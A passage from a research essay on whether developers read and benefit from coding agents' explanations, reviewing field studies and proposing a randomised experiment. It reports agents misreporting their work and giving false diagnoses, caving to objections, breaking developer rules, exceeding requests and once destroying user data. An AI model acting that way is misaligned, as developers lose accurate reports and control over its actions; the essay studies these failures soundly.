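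In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in software they had contributed to before. The developers used the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with a model that is now old. The agent gave three accounts of its work: a live trace of its steps, a written explanation at the end, and a diff showing the lines of code it had changed.

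Participants watched the trace live for 95% of the responses that changed code. They reviewed the diff after 67% of these responses, but the explanation after only 31%. They reviewed both after 23%, so they read the explanation without checking the diff after only about 8%. When they ranked the agent's features afterwards, detailed explanations of code changes came last. The three participants who already knew Cursor read explanations after 18% of these responses, compared with 35% for the others. People may read explanations less as they gain experience, though three participants are very few to judge from.

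Length was one reason for the lack of interest. Several participants complained that the explanations were too wordy, and one searched the web for a documentation link without noticing that the agent had already supplied it. Another reason was that when a participant objected to an explanation, the agent tended to agree at once and offer a new one that contradicted it. One participant avoided this by asking open questions, such as whether a change had any negative consequences, instead of telling the agent what was wrong. This participant solved the issue and also found related problems in the code.

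This is direct evidence about how developers treat an agent's explanation of a code change, but it may not carry over to diagnoses of failed runs. A developer can check a small change by reading the changed lines, but she has no equally short alternative to reading the diagnosis of a 60-step run, so she might be more likely to read it. Participants were also thinking aloud, which may have raised these figures.

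Kumar and colleagues counted an issue as solved if the participant was satisfied enough with the fix to submit it, in some cases after further tests or configuration. By that standard, participants solved 16 of 29 issues, not counting four they dropped for outside reasons. But a participant who wrongly believed the agent's claim of success would also have been satisfied, so the success rate can't show how often explanations misled people.

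### When people check an agent's claims

When an agent asks permission to delete a file or run a command, it also gives an account of what it is about to do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. To check on the agent, 73.9% said they review its changes by hand, 67.0% said they look at its reasoning, logs or trace, and 39.1% said they use another tool or agent.

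Developers decide how closely to check an agent's action mainly by how dangerous or surprising it looks. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% take more care over unexpected requests. One interviewee steps in when an agent reports doing something but doesn't show the changes.

Practitioners also described checking less as they got used to an agent or ran short of time. About a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 42.1% sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described testing the result without reading anything and shipping it if it worked.

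These habits are mostly reasonable ways to prevent damage, but they would not have caught the wrong sales total. A script that reads a file and adds up a column is neither dangerous nor surprising, so few of these practitioners would have looked closely at step 14. The agent's report that it had finished would have seemed just as ordinary.

Salerno and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence of when people decide to check a claim, but not of whether their checks catch false claims. The evidence is also self-reported. For example, 73.0% of survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's role.

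Logged approvals would not show how careful people are. *From Delegation to Action Approval* describes usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than others do, but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be checking less, or they may be watching the work instead of answering prompts.

### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

Developers who check an agent's report and find it false often tell the agent so. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such objections in 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, whose developers had published their logs or opted into public logging. Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back.

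A language model picked out 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass kept 16,118 of them. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The episodes took seven main forms:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had set | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
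| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| Ran commands or tools incorrectly | 2.9% |

*(The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can take several forms.)*

When agents misreported their work, they usually claimed success too early. In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, they got an error because the database lacked a required column.

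An agent can give a false diagnosis like the one that blamed a timeout for the wrong sales total. One developer shared build errors that named particular files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings at the hosting service. The developer ran the build again and got errors in the same files. In both sessions, the developer discovered the falsehood by running the software, not by reading the agent's account more carefully.

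Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports did not necessarily become more frequent, because the overall rate of misalignment per developer message fell. Command-line agents also became more common in the data, and misreporting makes up a larger share of their episodes (26.7%, compared with 20.4% for agents inside a code editor). The increase in misreporting's share was not statistically significant within either group.

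Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in the log for only 1,504 episodes (9.33%). In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer explicitly objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

The data don't establish that people have to correct 91% of agents' errors, because for most episodes the log doesn't show how the problem ended. The definition also raises the figure, because it normally excludes mistakes that an agent notices and repairs before the developer objects.

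An agent's agreement also doesn't prove that the developer was right. The agent in Kumar and colleagues' study gave in to almost any objection. This hardly matters when an agent has misread a request, since the developer knows what she wanted. But she can be wrong about the cause of a bug, and the log may look the same whether the agent abandoned a correct diagnosis under pressure or corrected a false one.

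### False reports that nobody challenged

A developer who believes a false report has no reason to dispute it, so the report never enters a collection of complaints. The log of the sales task would end with the agent's claim of success and might never include the accountant's discovery a week later.

Tang and colleagues exclude problems that developers silently work around, and they acknowledge that this makes some categories less complete than others. For judging whether explanations are trustworthy, the false reports that developers believed are probably a more serious omission, because a more convincing false report is less likely to be counted. In a hypothetical case, agents write 100 false reports and developers challenge 60. A new version writes 100 equally false but more persuasive reports, and developers challenge only 30. Complaints have halved, but the number of unchallenged false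 reports has risen from 40 to 70.

The 22.6% is therefore a share of visible breakdowns, not the share of agents' reports that are false. To estimate the share of false reports, researchers have to check reports whether or not anyone complained, as Yang and colleagues did with their sample.

The same gap makes it hard to compare agents in code editors with agents on the command line. Editors had 0.132 episodes per developer message, and the command line had 0.051. Command-line agents may cause fewer problems per message, or developers who hand over whole tasks may notice fewer problems. Tang and colleagues also report that 90.5% of episodes led only to extra effort and lost trust, without damaging the system. That is reassuring about the problems developers caught, but the study could not have counted damage that nobody noticed.

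### Reviews became less detailed everywhere

Developers who use agents for months might gradually stop checking the agents' work. Awan (2026) looked for this by comparing the behaviour of 669 developers across 103 repositories before and after they adopted agents. The developers' code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

Anyone with only these data might conclude that agents had made the reviewers careless. But Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories without agent activity and found the same changes there. The comparison, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change among the adopters:

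**effect = (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)**

For instance, if the average number of comments per review drops from five to three in both groups, the estimated effect of adopting agents is (3 − 5) − (3 − 5) = 0.

Given the control group, we therefore can't conclude that adopting agents caused the decline. Reviewers may still be less thorough than they were. AI in general may also have contributed, because developers in the control repositories may have used AI tools that left no trace there, or agents may have changed expectations about reviewing across the industry. The calculation also assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had adopted agents.

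Agent use was associated with a 76.8% increase in the length of the descriptions that accompany proposed code changes. These descriptions explain the changes to reviewers, and Awan interprets the increase as more documentation by developers. But agents may have written much of the extra text, and a longer description isn't necessarily more accurate. The study provides only indirect evidence about explanations, because a reviewer could finish faster either by relying on the description or by ignoring it.

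### Felt and measured benefit

Developers' own reports of whether explanations save them time may be unreliable, because people can get even the direction of such an effect wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

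The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their working time by 19%.

The measured times also came from the developers, who logged how long they spent on each task. They misjudged how AI had changed those times. A developer who spends 119 minutes on a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken her without it. Similarly, a developer who repairs an agent with the help of a diagnosis can report how long the repair took, but she has to guess how much time the diagnosis saved. A sincere rating of usefulness, like one on a trust scale, may therefore be positive when it should be negative, or the reverse.

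The trial tested AI tools as a whole, so it doesn't show that explanations slow developers down. Its measured slowdown is also out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and had problems because more developers refused to work without AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for ten developers from the original trial (uncertainty range −38% to +9%) and by 4% for 47 new developers (−15% to +9%). Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR therefore considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

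Self-reports have since become much more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of three times. Seven respondents claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more measures. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two cases don't show that the typical answer is too high, and today's tools may well produce large speedups. But the only study METR knew of that had compared perceived and measured gains in the same developers was its own 2025 trial, so nobody knows how large the gap is now.

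METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design measures the benefit from the finished work, and nobody has to work without AI.

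### Why field data can't replace an experiment

Field studies can include pressures and habits that are hard to reproduce in an hour-long laboratory session with an unfamiliar agent. In one of Tang and colleagues' sessions, an agent's repeated changes to a login system destroyed users' data, a greater loss than any laboratory participant risks. Kumar and colleagues' participants could use what they knew about the code to judge an agent's claims. Some of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study had stopped reading requests closely, but only after seeing many similar ones.

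In real work, usually nobody has independently established the true cause of a failure. In 27% of all episodes, and in nearly half of those that involved misreporting, Tang and colleagues could not determine from the log why the breakdown had happened. With only the log, a researcher often can't tell whether a developer was right to accept a diagnosis.

Developers also choose when to read an explanation, which can hide its benefit. Suppose a diagnosis helps them repair 20 of 50 hard failures instead of 10. If they open it only for hard failures, and repair 40 of 50 easy failures without it, their success rate is 40% with the diagnosis and 80% without it, which makes the diagnosis look harmful. Assigning the diagnosis at random among hard failures and among easy ones would reveal the benefit, but none of these field studies assigned explanations at random.

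## How user studies are usually run, and a design that would answer the question

Researchers could assign explanations at random to avoid the problem of developers opening them only for hard failures. But most research on explanations doesn't include an experiment with people. Three reviews of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, cover how often and how researchers run such experiments.

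### How often researchers involve people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They narrowed the results in steps:

| Papers that... | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| mention explainable AI or a similar term in the title or abstract | 18,254 | 100% |
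| also mention something like "user evaluation" or "human feedback" there | 253 | 1.39% |
| present an explanation method (and are not, say, essays on the field) | 237 | 1.30% |
| tested it with people | 128 | 0.70% |

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that the team had expected 30% or 40% of explainable AI papers to include a test with people. Even among the 237 papers whose abstracts suggested some human involvement, 109 had no such test. Some of the 109 papers argued that their method was explainable by design, and others only compared its output with labels that people had written earlier.

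The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because the search could easily miss user studies. To pass the second step, an abstract needed a word like "human" or "user" closely followed by one like "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "User study" is a common phrase, but it didn't count, and neither did "participants". The abstracts of two papers newer than the search, one by Joshi and one by Baer and colleagues, both describe "a user study" and would have failed this step.

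Other reviews found many more studies. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, analysed 220 published by July 2022. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies for *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*. If all 607 were among Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers, the share with user studies would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error in their own count would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested explanations with users. The share depends on which papers one counts, but it is a small minority in all these counts.

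This wouldn't matter much if other researchers tested the methods. But Srinivas reports in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that most explainability papers accepted at three top machine-learning conferences propose new methods, and very few deal with applications or evaluation.

### What the studies leave out

Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies fall short on reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline or use of placebo explanations. Most also use participants and settings that bear little resemblance to the real ones. Pičulin and colleagues argue that explanations exist to meet people's needs, so researchers can learn an explanation's value only by studying people. They want higher standards for user studies, more recognition for good ones and less reliance on automated metrics.

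Some questions still need automated checks. A rerun can establish whether step 14 caused the wrong sales total, which developers' reactions can't do. But researchers should stop assuming that an explanation with a good automated score will help a developer. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, consider user studies indispensable for judging whether explanations are informative and usable, though they complain that researchers adopted them without clear guidelines and produced a confusing set of findings.

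Some of the studies that Suh and colleagues read were almost certain to produce a favorable result. They asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether an output was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and one with grammatical errors or flawed logic. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many studies used college students in place of the intended users, such as pilots or doctors, and some relied on two or three experts.

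The choice of baseline can decide a study's result. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) criticises the common practice of comparing people who get an explanation with people who get none. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who saw an AI's answer and an explanation outperformed people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who saw only the AI's answer by 0.09, which suggests that most of the apparent benefit of the explanations came from the answers.

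Weaker methods also seem to produce results more favorable to explanations. Explanations had an advantage of 0.28 standard deviations over the AI's answer alone in studies with a high risk of bias, for instance from selective reporting, and 0.05 in studies with a low risk. More user studies would therefore help if their risk of bias were low, but more high-risk studies would make explanations look better than they are.

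Haag's 0.09 doesn't apply directly to agents, because a diagnosis of a failure is itself the answer. The closest equivalent to an answer without an explanation would be a note that step 14 is wrong, with no reason given.

Peters and Carman found that 194 of the 220 studies gave no reason for their number of participants. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Yet 150 of the 220 drew conclusions about users or people in general.

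Peters and Carman used a strict test, counting a paper's conclusion as over-general if even one present-tense sentence described what people prefer, regardless of qualifications elsewhere in the paper. They suggest writing that participants "preferred" something instead. That is more accurate, but a reader choosing a debugging tool still has to guess whether the result holds for her team. For developers, that guess is very uncertain because only 23 of the 220 studies were aimed purely at technical experts, while 152 were aimed at laypeople.

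### Crossing correctness with clarity

The timeout explanation and the column explanation from the sales example would make a poor experiment on their own. The wrong one is clear and the right one is dense. If developers repaired the agent equally often with both, clear wording might have made up for a false diagnosis, or neither wording nor truth might have mattered. To separate the two, a researcher has to test correct and wrong explanations in both clear and dense wording:

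| | Clear | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | At step 14, the agent added up the price of one unit instead of the full value of each sale. Make it use the full values. | The step 14 script maps "amount" to index 3 (unit_price), not 5 (line_total), so the aggregation sums per-unit values. Remap the field. |
| **Wrong** | At step 9, the connection failed and the agent got only part of the file. Make it check that the file is complete. | The step 9 request times out and the retry returns a truncated row set, so the aggregation runs on partial input. Validate the row count. |

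The two correct versions make the same claims as each other, as do the two wrong ones. All four name a step and a remedy, so developers can't pick out the wrong ones by their vagueness. Ideally, the wrong explanations are mistakes that a diagnosing model has made, because invented ones could easily be more or less convincing than real ones.

Three further conditions show what the explanations are worth. In one, developers have only the trace. In another, they also get a placebo, such as "One of the agent's steps led to an incorrect result. Find that step, correct it and run the task again." In the last, they can question a strong general-purpose model about the trace, as any developer now can. Each comparison answers a different question:

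| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Correct and wrong, in the same wording | How far repairs depend on the explanation being true |
| Clear and dense, when both are correct | Whether easier wording helps developers use a right diagnosis |
| Clear and dense, when both are wrong | Whether easier wording makes a wrong diagnosis do more harm |
| Correct explanation and trace only | How much a right diagnosis helps |
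| Wrong explanation and trace only | How much a wrong diagnosis hurts |
| Correct explanation and placebo | How much of the benefit comes from the content, as opposed to having a text to read |
| The tool's usual mix and a general-purpose model | Whether the tool adds anything to what developers already have |

One workable design splits developers into five groups, which get clear explanations, dense explanations, placebo explanations, the trace alone, or a general-purpose model. Every developer has the trace and works through six failures with the same kind of help. In the clear and dense groups, each developer gets both correct and wrong explanations. If the tool is right about two thirds of the time in practice, four of the six explanations should be correct. An even split would measure the harm of wrong explanations more precisely, but it would also teach developers to distrust the tool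 more than they would at work.

By the third failure, members of the placebo group will have noticed that the text is useless and stopped reading it, so the first failure gives the fairest comparison. The researcher should use one version of the general-purpose model throughout, give it the whole trace and save the conversations. She can then mark the model's diagnoses as right or wrong too, and see whether a difference between the tool and the model comes from accuracy or presentation.

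### Choosing the failures and scoring the repairs

The failures should come from real use. If the researcher takes them only from complaints, she will miss failures like the wrong sales total, which nobody noticed for a week. She should also check the results of a random sample of runs that appeared to succeed.

The researcher has to establish the causes before any developer sees the failures, and she can't leave this to a model. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) cites TRAIL, a set of human-annotated agent traces on which advanced models were unreliable at finding and diagnosing failures. A model can still save work by proposing candidate causes. The method of Bonagiri and colleagues, which tries small corrections at every step, could produce a shortlist for experts to examine. The researcher would then correct the chosen step, rerun the agent several times, and compare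 the results with unedited reruns. She will have to drop failures with no clear cause and should report how many she dropped.

Each developer submits a changed agent, which the researcher runs on tasks the developer has not seen. For the sales example, these could be 20 files from other companies, with the columns in different orders and an occasional timeout. A developer who only told the agent to use column 5, or only added a check that the file was complete, would fail this test.

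The researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as a repair. Suppose the agent must get at least 18 of the 20 totals right. An agent that is right 95% of the time would pass about 92% of such tests, and one that is right 70% of the time would pass only about 4%. Reruns take none of the developers' time, so the researcher can easily add more files to better distinguish reliable agents from unreliable ones.

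The researcher should also record whether each developer named the true cause, whether she accepted the explanation, how long she took and how much she trusted it. A count of repairs alone would not distinguish a developer who rejected a wrong explanation and then ran out of time from one who believed it.

### How many developers

By convention, researchers plan for 80% power at the 5% level. That means an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real, and a 5% chance if there is no effect. To compare two groups with repair rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

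**n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the rates in the AgentStepper study, 60% and 17%, the formula gives 19 people per group. For 60% and 40%, it gives 97. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, requires roughly 24 and 107 people per group.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. This makes it risky to choose a study's size based on a striking result from a small study. If a researcher recruited 19 people per group because she expected rates of 60% and 17%, but the true rates were 60% and 40%, she would have only about a 23% chance of a significant result.

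It is safer to choose a sample size that can detect the smallest difference that would matter to developers. Planning for a much smaller one has little benefit. Detecting an advantage of 0.09 standard deviations, the average in Haag's comparison with AI answers alone, would take about 1,940 people per group, and few developers would change tools for an advantage that small.

Baer and colleagues did plan their study of partly wrong explanations in this way, but accuracy varied more than they expected. They chose about 50 people per group by assuming that individual accuracy would have a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points. Among people given fully correct explanations, it was 23.7 points, because some learned to predict the AI very well and others stayed near chance. They think this spread probably contributed to the inconclusive comparison between explanations that were 100% and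 85% correct. A pilot study can reveal such a spread before the main study.

They also decided beforehand that a loss of 10 points would matter, and tested whether they could rule out a loss that large. They could rule it out between 70% and 55% correctness. This is much more informative than a nonsignificant result alone. A researcher would need this kind of test to claim that clear wording does no harm when the explanation is wrong.

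That claim is about an interaction, meaning that the effect of clarity depends on correctness. Suppose developers repair 60% of agents when given clear, correct explanations, 40% when given dense, correct ones, and 20% when given wrong ones, whether clear or dense. The interaction is (60 − 40) − (20 − 20) = 20 points. Estimating it requires four repair rates, each with its own error, whereas simply comparing 60% with 40% requires two. If each developer worked on one failure, the researcher would need about 157 developers in each of the four groups, or 628 altogether, compared with 194 for the simple comparison.

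The interaction is worth the effort because it determines whether a tool's designers should make its explanations clearer. Suppose clear wording raises the repair rate by 20 points when the explanation is correct and lowers it by 10 points when it is wrong. If a share *c* of explanations is correct, the average gain is 20*c* − 10(1 − *c*), which is positive only if *c* is above one third. Below that share, clearer writing would make things worse. (This larger interaction, 30 points, would also be easier to detect.)

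If each developer debugs six failures instead of one, the study needs fewer developers, but not six times fewer, because one person's results tend to be similar. A good debugger, for example, will tend to succeed on all six. If the correlation between one developer's results is 0.2, her six results give as much information about her group as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3 results from different people. A group of 33 developers could then replace one of 97, and five groups would need 165 developers in total. Comparing two wordings on wrong explanations alone would still take about 59 developers per wording, because each developer sees only two wrong explanations.

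The failures differ too, and they are only a sample of the failures that developers meet. The analysis should therefore include a term for each developer's skill and one for each failure's difficulty:

**log-odds of repair = β₀ + β₁·correct + β₂·clear + β₃·(correct × clear) + developer + failure**

Here "correct" and "clear" are 1 or 0, and β₃ measures the interaction in log-odds. This mixed-effects model should also let the effect of explanations vary between failures. Otherwise, a tool that helps a lot with failures involving wrong columns, but not with any others, could appear to work in general.

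Recruiting more developers can't make up for using too few failures. With 24 failures, each used in every condition, a researcher could begin to generalize to other failures, even though each developer would still see only six.

### Objections

The obvious objection is cost. Baer and colleagues paid each of their 200 participants £3, or £600 in total, for a task that typically took 12 minutes. If 165 developers spent half an hour on each of six failures, they would work for 495 hours. At £60 an hour, that comes to almost £30,000, not including the cost of preparing the failures. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), an account by researchers who ran user studies on practical tasks, calls rigorous evaluation important but hard and time-consuming. In those studies, popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the uses that had motivated the methods,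 and discovering this after adopting a tool would be expensive too.

Few teams need all five groups, though. A company deciding whether to buy a diagnosis tool can compare the tool's usual output with a general-purpose model's, which takes 66 developers and about 200 hours under the same assumptions. It can also check the tool's diagnoses first, without participants, and skip the study if most are wrong.

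Suh and colleagues compare untested explanations to a drug sold without clinical trials. The comparison is a little unfair, because a developer can check a diagnosis against the trace and reject it. A small study is reasonable for a low-stakes tool if its conclusions are also modest. Peters and Carman accept small studies for early feedback, but only 11 of the 220 studies they reviewed were presented as preliminary or exploratory.

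Experienced agent developers are also hard to find, and researchers may be tempted to recruit students, who may respond differently to wrong explanations. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and others in which wrong explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help, particularly if they were not experts. A study with students might therefore exaggerate the harm, although expertise can also mislead people, as it did the doctors who judged X-ray models. Researchers should recruit from several companies, record participants' experience and check whether the results vary with it.

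In response to complaints about imperfect samples, Suh and colleagues say that researchers also use imperfect datasets to test AI models. That is a fair defence of testing 60 developers from three companies, but it doesn't justify a claim about all developers.

The trace-only group may be the hardest to fill, because many developers in METR's second trial refused to work without AI or held back tasks. If recruitment stalls, this group is the best one to shrink, since the general-purpose model is the more realistic baseline. Without a trace-only group, though, the researcher can't tell whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

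Deliberately giving people wrong explanations raises an ethical problem, because the effects can last. In *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2024), 160 people made decisions with an AI's help, and wrong explanations left them less able to do the task on their own afterwards. A developer might similarly leave the experiment believing that her file server cuts files short.

The researcher can tell participants at the start that some explanations will be wrong and roughly how many, without revealing which. This may make them warier, but a responsible vendor would publish the same figure. The agents should run on copies of the data so a bad repair can't damage anything. At the end, participants should learn the true cause of each failure. Since Spitzer and colleagues found effects on what people had learned, it would be sensible to ask a few questions afterwards to check that the false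 beliefs are gone. Developers who already use such tools face little extra risk, because they read wrong diagnoses at work, where nobody corrects them afterwards.

Finally, the agent may be obsolete before the study ends. Recruiting 165 developers could take months, and by then the company may have replaced the agent and the model that writes the diagnoses. Developers can still diagnose an old run from its stored trace. But scoring a repair requires running the old agent, so the researcher needs a model whose weights she can keep, or a promise from the provider to keep that version available.

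Some of the results will also still apply after the agent changes. The share of correct diagnoses can change with every new version, but researchers can measure it again without participants. Developers' responses to correct and wrong diagnoses probably change more slowly. With the invented values from the benefit formula, increasing the share of correct diagnoses from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the predicted benefit from 18 to 34 extra causes found per 100 failures.

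That prediction could be too high, because a better tool's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot and developers may check it less. A small follow-up with a few dozen developers and new failures could reveal a large error in the prediction, with much less effort than repeating the whole study.
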